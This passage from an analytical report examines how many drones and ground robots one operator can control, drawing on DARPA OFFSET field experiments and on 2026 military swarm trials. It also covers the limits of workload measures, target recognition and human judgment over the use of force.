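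CCAST's fleet was also less varied than the word "heterogeneous" may suggest. It included five models, but 81 of the 91 vehicles on 16 November were aircraft. When the dispatcher software chose aircraft for a survey, it factored in where their cameras pointed but not their model. The commander therefore had to deal with the differences between vehicles mainly when choosing them by hand.

### Northrop Grumman's count of 174

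Northrop Grumman had one operator control 174 vehicles, all of them physical. The program was meant to test whether one operator could control more than 150 drones, and Taranta and colleagues write that "this final result proved that it is possible".

The team reportedly used these vehicles simultaneously, but "simultaneously" is not defined precisely. A robot in use might be scanning a roof, holding its position or waiting after a failed task.

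CCAST's records allow a partial check of the figure of 174. Adams and colleagues list Northrop Grumman's contribution to the joint shift on the afternoon of 18 November as 90 UAVs, 90 UGVs and one fixed-wing aircraft, or 181 vehicles. If the figure of 174 comes from that shift, Northrop Grumman left out seven aircraft that were in the town. Its count would then exclude some of the vehicles set out, but it could still include robots that were not moving.

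Taranta and colleagues' most detailed published results come from a smaller swarm. In a run with 100 robots, the organizers' software recorded about 600 detected artifacts in the first 20 minutes, and the total kept rising. This is good evidence that a large swarm was doing useful reconnaissance under one operator, but it does not show how hard the operator was working.

The evidence on vehicle numbers and the evidence on workload come from different teams. Northrop Grumman had well over a hundred real vehicles under one operator but did not measure workload. The workload measurements come from CCAST, which did not have a hundred deployed real vehicles under one commander.

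### Commanders who had built the system

The "single human" in CCAST's results was one of two people, both core members of the team that had been developing the system since October 2017. Commander 1 had completed shifts at every field experiment, and Commander 2 had attended FX-3 and FX-6. Both were between 31 and 40 years old, had at least a bachelor's degree and played video games for three to eight hours a week. They rated themselves as very or highly proficient with I3.

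Adams and colleagues give practical reasons for using team members. The swarm was large and expensive, the technology was still changing, and a mistake could injure someone. These are good reasons not to give a beginner control of a hundred aircraft, but using team members meant that the trial tested the system with people who knew its faults.

That knowledge helped during the midday shift on 17 November, when Commander 2 repaired I3 after it failed to display an order and later restored the missing vehicle positions by changing a communication port. A soldier trained only to give orders would probably have had to call an engineer.

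Developers also know how the automation is likely to behave, which helped Commander 1 when placing waypoints. A new user would have to learn this through training or failed orders.

A test with soldiers would show how long they take to reach a set standard and how many never do. It would also show how much performance varies between people, which a sample of two commanders is too small to establish. If most trainees could run forty vehicles but only a few could run a hundred, an army would need to plan for forty per commander or select its commanders carefully.

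The objections about cost and safety apply much less to simulation. Untrained people tried I3 with a virtual swarm, and the team could have measured how well they did before putting the best of them in charge of real vehicles. The results would have overstated how well people would do with real vehicles, because virtual ones always carried out commands, but they would have included people who had not written the software.

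Recent Army trials show both the value and the difficulty of using ordinary soldiers. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) describes scouts who tested new drones during a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The Army kept the manufacturers out of the training area so the soldiers would have to fight without their support.

One soldier reported that a drone took up to ten minutes to assemble and take down and had a 30-second delay. The manufacturer, Teledyne FLIR, called the delay "suspect" and asked what had gone wrong with the setup. Its spokesperson said the company had very little time to train the operators. The exercise revealed problems that an expert might have avoided or fixed without mentioning them, but with no engineers present, it was hard to tell whether the user or the machine was at fault.

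A test with soldiers would also have to count everyone who helps, because one person may be able to direct a swarm on a display while several others struggle to carry what it needs. At Fort Irwin, the scouts worked in teams of three or four and had to carry the equipment themselves. They first took 11 batteries for one model of drone to an observation post, but this exhausted everyone, so they settled on two.

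### Did the swarm complete its missions?

Adams and colleagues say the commanders completed their missions, but they publish no mission score or general criterion for success. They describe what the commanders ordered, when vehicles stopped and how workload changed, but do not list which high-value targets the swarm secured in each shift.

On 16 November, the team aimed to launch every working vehicle at once and keep the swarm busy, which gives a rough standard for judging the result. Commander 2 deployed 74 of the 91 available vehicles (81%) in the first 35 minutes, a large share but not the whole swarm. Commander 2 said afterward that the team had accomplished its major goal and done well.

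A swarm could achieve that aim by flying around the town for half an hour without finding anything. Later in the shift, the commander launched the second phase of the mission plan, which should have used the collected information to locate the target, but Adams and colleagues do not report whether it did.

Other shifts are harder to call successful. Network failures took up most of the midday shift on 17 November. Adams and colleagues do not say that the swarm ever neutralized the fortified artifact in the two-commander shift the next day.

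Northrop Grumman published more about what its swarm found. If each of the 600 detections in the first 20 minutes was of a different printed tag, the swarm had found about a third of the 1,901 tags in the town. Taranta and colleagues also map the area that the robots covered during a run. Detections and coverage are useful measures of reconnaissance, but the swarm could have made many detections without completing the raid.

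The organizers' data could have supported a more detailed assessment, such as a mission score that combined the share of important artifacts found, the time needed to locate the high-value target, the number of vehicles lost and whether the swarm secured the target.

The workload estimates cannot replace such a score. A commander's workload can be normal because the swarm is working well or because the commander can do nothing with it. Of the moments reported for 18 November, Commander 1's estimated workload was lowest when neither commander could contact the vehicles.

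Adams and colleagues also did not compare the same mission with one commander and with several, or with swarms of 25, 50 and 100 vehicles. Such runs could have shown whether the last fifty robots improved the result enough to justify the extra traffic and work, and whether one person became the bottleneck. If adding a second commander let the same swarm secure its target twice as fast, a normal workload for one person would not show that the second was unnecessary.

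Changing weather and scenarios would have made these comparisons difficult in the field, but the teams could have alternated the experimental conditions across days or run most of the comparison in simulation. Without such a comparison, FX-6 shows that one commander could launch and direct many vehicles, but not how well that arrangement performed against the alternatives.

### Real streets with labeled targets

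FX-6 was much closer to real operations than a laboratory study. According to Adams and colleagues, the weather and constantly changing situations made the evaluation too messy to reproduce in a laboratory. This makes the results more informative about how a commander copes with blocked or missing robots.

The tags made recognizing targets far easier than it would be in combat. DARPA used them so the teams could concentrate on making the swarm larger.

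Without tags, each robot would have to identify people and objects from camera images or electronic signals. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this could produce more false identifications and increase the commander's workload. They say the size of the effect is unknown and would depend on the error rate, the interface and any software that helps the commander decide.

Even a low error rate could take up much of the operator's time. Northrop Grumman's swarm detected about 600 artifacts in 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. If 5% of the identifications had been wrong and the operator had spent 20 seconds correcting each one, the corrections would have taken about ten minutes, half of the available time. The operator would also have needed some way to tell which 30 of the 600 were wrong.

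Confidence scores could help with that. The software might report an 80% chance that a figure is hostile, rather than reporting it as a fact, and the commander could check only the doubtful detections. But if the software marked one detection in five as doubtful and each check took ten seconds, the 120 checks would fill all 20 minutes.

Raising the threshold for asking the commander would reduce interruptions but let more mistakes through. I3 automatically hides less relevant artifacts, so it would be more likely to hide a hostile that the software had misclassified as harmless. The commander might notice the error only after losing several vehicles near it, and would then have to find out why they had stopped.

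One remedy is to send a second robot for another look, which relieves the commander of some of the checking but uses flight time and adds traffic around the target. The benefit would depend on how different the second view was, since two robots with the same camera and software may make the same mistake.

More recent trials have included some autonomous target finding. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) reports that soldiers from Australia, the US and Britain, the three members of the AUKUS defense partnership, tested swarms that picked out targets in woodland on Salisbury Plain in England. Trials like this come closer to the problem of recognizing targets, which OFFSET largely avoided.

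CCAST's design also depended on reliable data links, which would be harder to maintain under attack. When a simulated enemy jammed the scouts' signals at Fort Irwin, they flew their drones higher to escape the interference. Ridges also cut the connection, and the scouts sometimes had to carry an antenna uphill to restore it, which could have revealed their position. A swarm commander could lose contact with dozens of robots at once in these conditions, rather than the single drone a scout would have to recover.

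### Deciding when to use force

OFFSET did not test whether a swarm commander could make sound decisions about killing people. The weapons were simulated, and the tags identified which figures were hostile. The commander still had to decide where to send vehicles and how much risk to accept, but a wrong decision could result only in a lost robot or lost time.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as issued in January 2023, required weapon designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase makes the quality of that judgment important but sets no fixed number of weapons per person. Demonstrating that one person can move a hundred robots is therefore not enough to show that they could responsibly direct a hundred armed ones.

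Decisions about targets are harder to combine than orders to move. A commander can send ten aircraft to a building with one order, but if they find ten people, the commander may have to judge each one separately. One may have a rifle, another may be surrendering and a third may live there.

Even good recognition software can flag many civilians as hostile. Suppose a swarm finds 100 people, 10 of them hostile, and the software classifies 90% of each group correctly. It will flag 9 of the 10 hostiles but also 9 of the 90 civilians. Half of the people it flags will be civilians, and the commander will have to tell the two groups apart.

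Without useful live video, CCAST's commander would have had little information for deciding whether to strike a target. At Fort Irwin, the soldiers made these decisions from video and thermal images. Ramontez Bennett, an infantry sergeant, said that to identify a target, he had to be able to describe what he saw. He also had to consider whether the target was worth a Bolt-M, a drone that destroys itself when it strikes. If he used it on people he could have engaged with another weapon, he would not have it if an armored vehicle appeared later. He wanted better optics for assessing targets.

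For that drone, the military required a person to take part in every decision involving artificial intelligence, its manufacturer, Anduril, told DefenseScoop. This is manageable when a soldier is considering one strike, but with a hundred armed robots, possible targets could appear faster than a commander could examine them.

A commander could instead approve a type of target in advance, such as any armored vehicle within a marked area for the next ten minutes. This would mean fewer decisions during the fight. But the commander would be deciding before seeing the vehicle or knowing who was near it, and would have to notice if conditions changed.

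To test this part of the job, researchers could show commanders ambiguous figures in simulation and record wrongful strikes, missed threats and the time taken for each decision. They could then increase the size of the swarm to find the point at which judgment gets worse. Neither OFFSET team published such a test. The maximum swarm size based on its results might be smaller than the one based on the workload measurements.

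### One-operator systems in 2026

Military officials and companies continue to promote systems that let one person control several drones. Most of the recent public demonstrations with a stated vehicle count were much smaller than FX-6, though some used live explosives.

On 8 January 2026, US troops tested armed drones at Camp Blanding, Florida, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). They launched four small drones toward a column of inflatable tanks. One drone acted as the leader and guided the other three to their targets. A defense official said that a single operator had commanded three different types of armed drone, which struck almost simultaneously.

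The software company Auterion gives a slightly different account in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. It dates the event to 13 January and says one operator used its software to hit three targets at the same time. Auterion called this a global first for lethal operations in which one person controls several small drones.

The test was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project to try out ways of fighting with and against systems that use artificial intelligence. The official did not tell DefenseScoop whether or how the drones had used AI, and the official's statement included nothing about the operator's workload. Nathan Ecelbarger, whose US National Drone Association helped run the demonstration, said the right ratio for much larger swarms was an open question that "won't be solved on paper or powerpoint".

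The scouts at Fort Irwin also had three drones linked by swarm software. Their commander, Captain Dominic Sparkling, said that one operator could fly all three and that this freed the operator and other soldiers for different tasks. He gave no measurement of the operator's workload.

The Army collected feedback from soldiers at the exercise. Its evaluators concentrated on a new command network and combined the soldiers' comments with data from the equipment, which could help them tell whether a user struggled because of the interface or because the network was slow. When DefenseScoop published its article in August, the Army's test command was still analyzing what the exercise had shown about the network and had no results to share.

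A larger effort, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, makes operator workload part of the competition. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, launched it in January with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Jamison (2026), in *DIU, DAWG & Navy Launch $100M Prize Challenge for Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator*, reports that the software should coordinate many kinds of vehicle to carry out a commander's intent while keeping human oversight.

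The competition's rounds get increasingly difficult, and companies that fail a round have to leave. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators test each entry live and consider whether it reduces the operator's workload and can work with a range of vehicles. The Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense, plans to publish the results after the competition ends.

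The official statements disclose very different things about what one person can do:

| System or trial | Vehicles per operator | What officials disclose about workload |
|---|---|---|
| Camp Blanding live-fire test | 3 | Nothing in the official's statement |
| Linked drones at Fort Irwin | 3 | The unit's commander says that soldiers are free for other tasks, but gives no measurement |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | A mixed fleet | Evaluators consider workload, with results to follow |

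The Orchestrator is also meant to change how people give orders. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group when the competition began, said commanders should be able to direct vehicles "through plain language". They would state the effect they want, any limits, the timing and the priorities, instead of using the menus and programming that current systems require.

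Spoken orders could remove some of the work that CCAST's commanders found most tedious, such as choosing vehicles by hand. But they would compete with conversation, which both commanders already found distracting. An operator would also have to check that the software had understood the order, especially if it limited where the vehicles could go or what they could attack.
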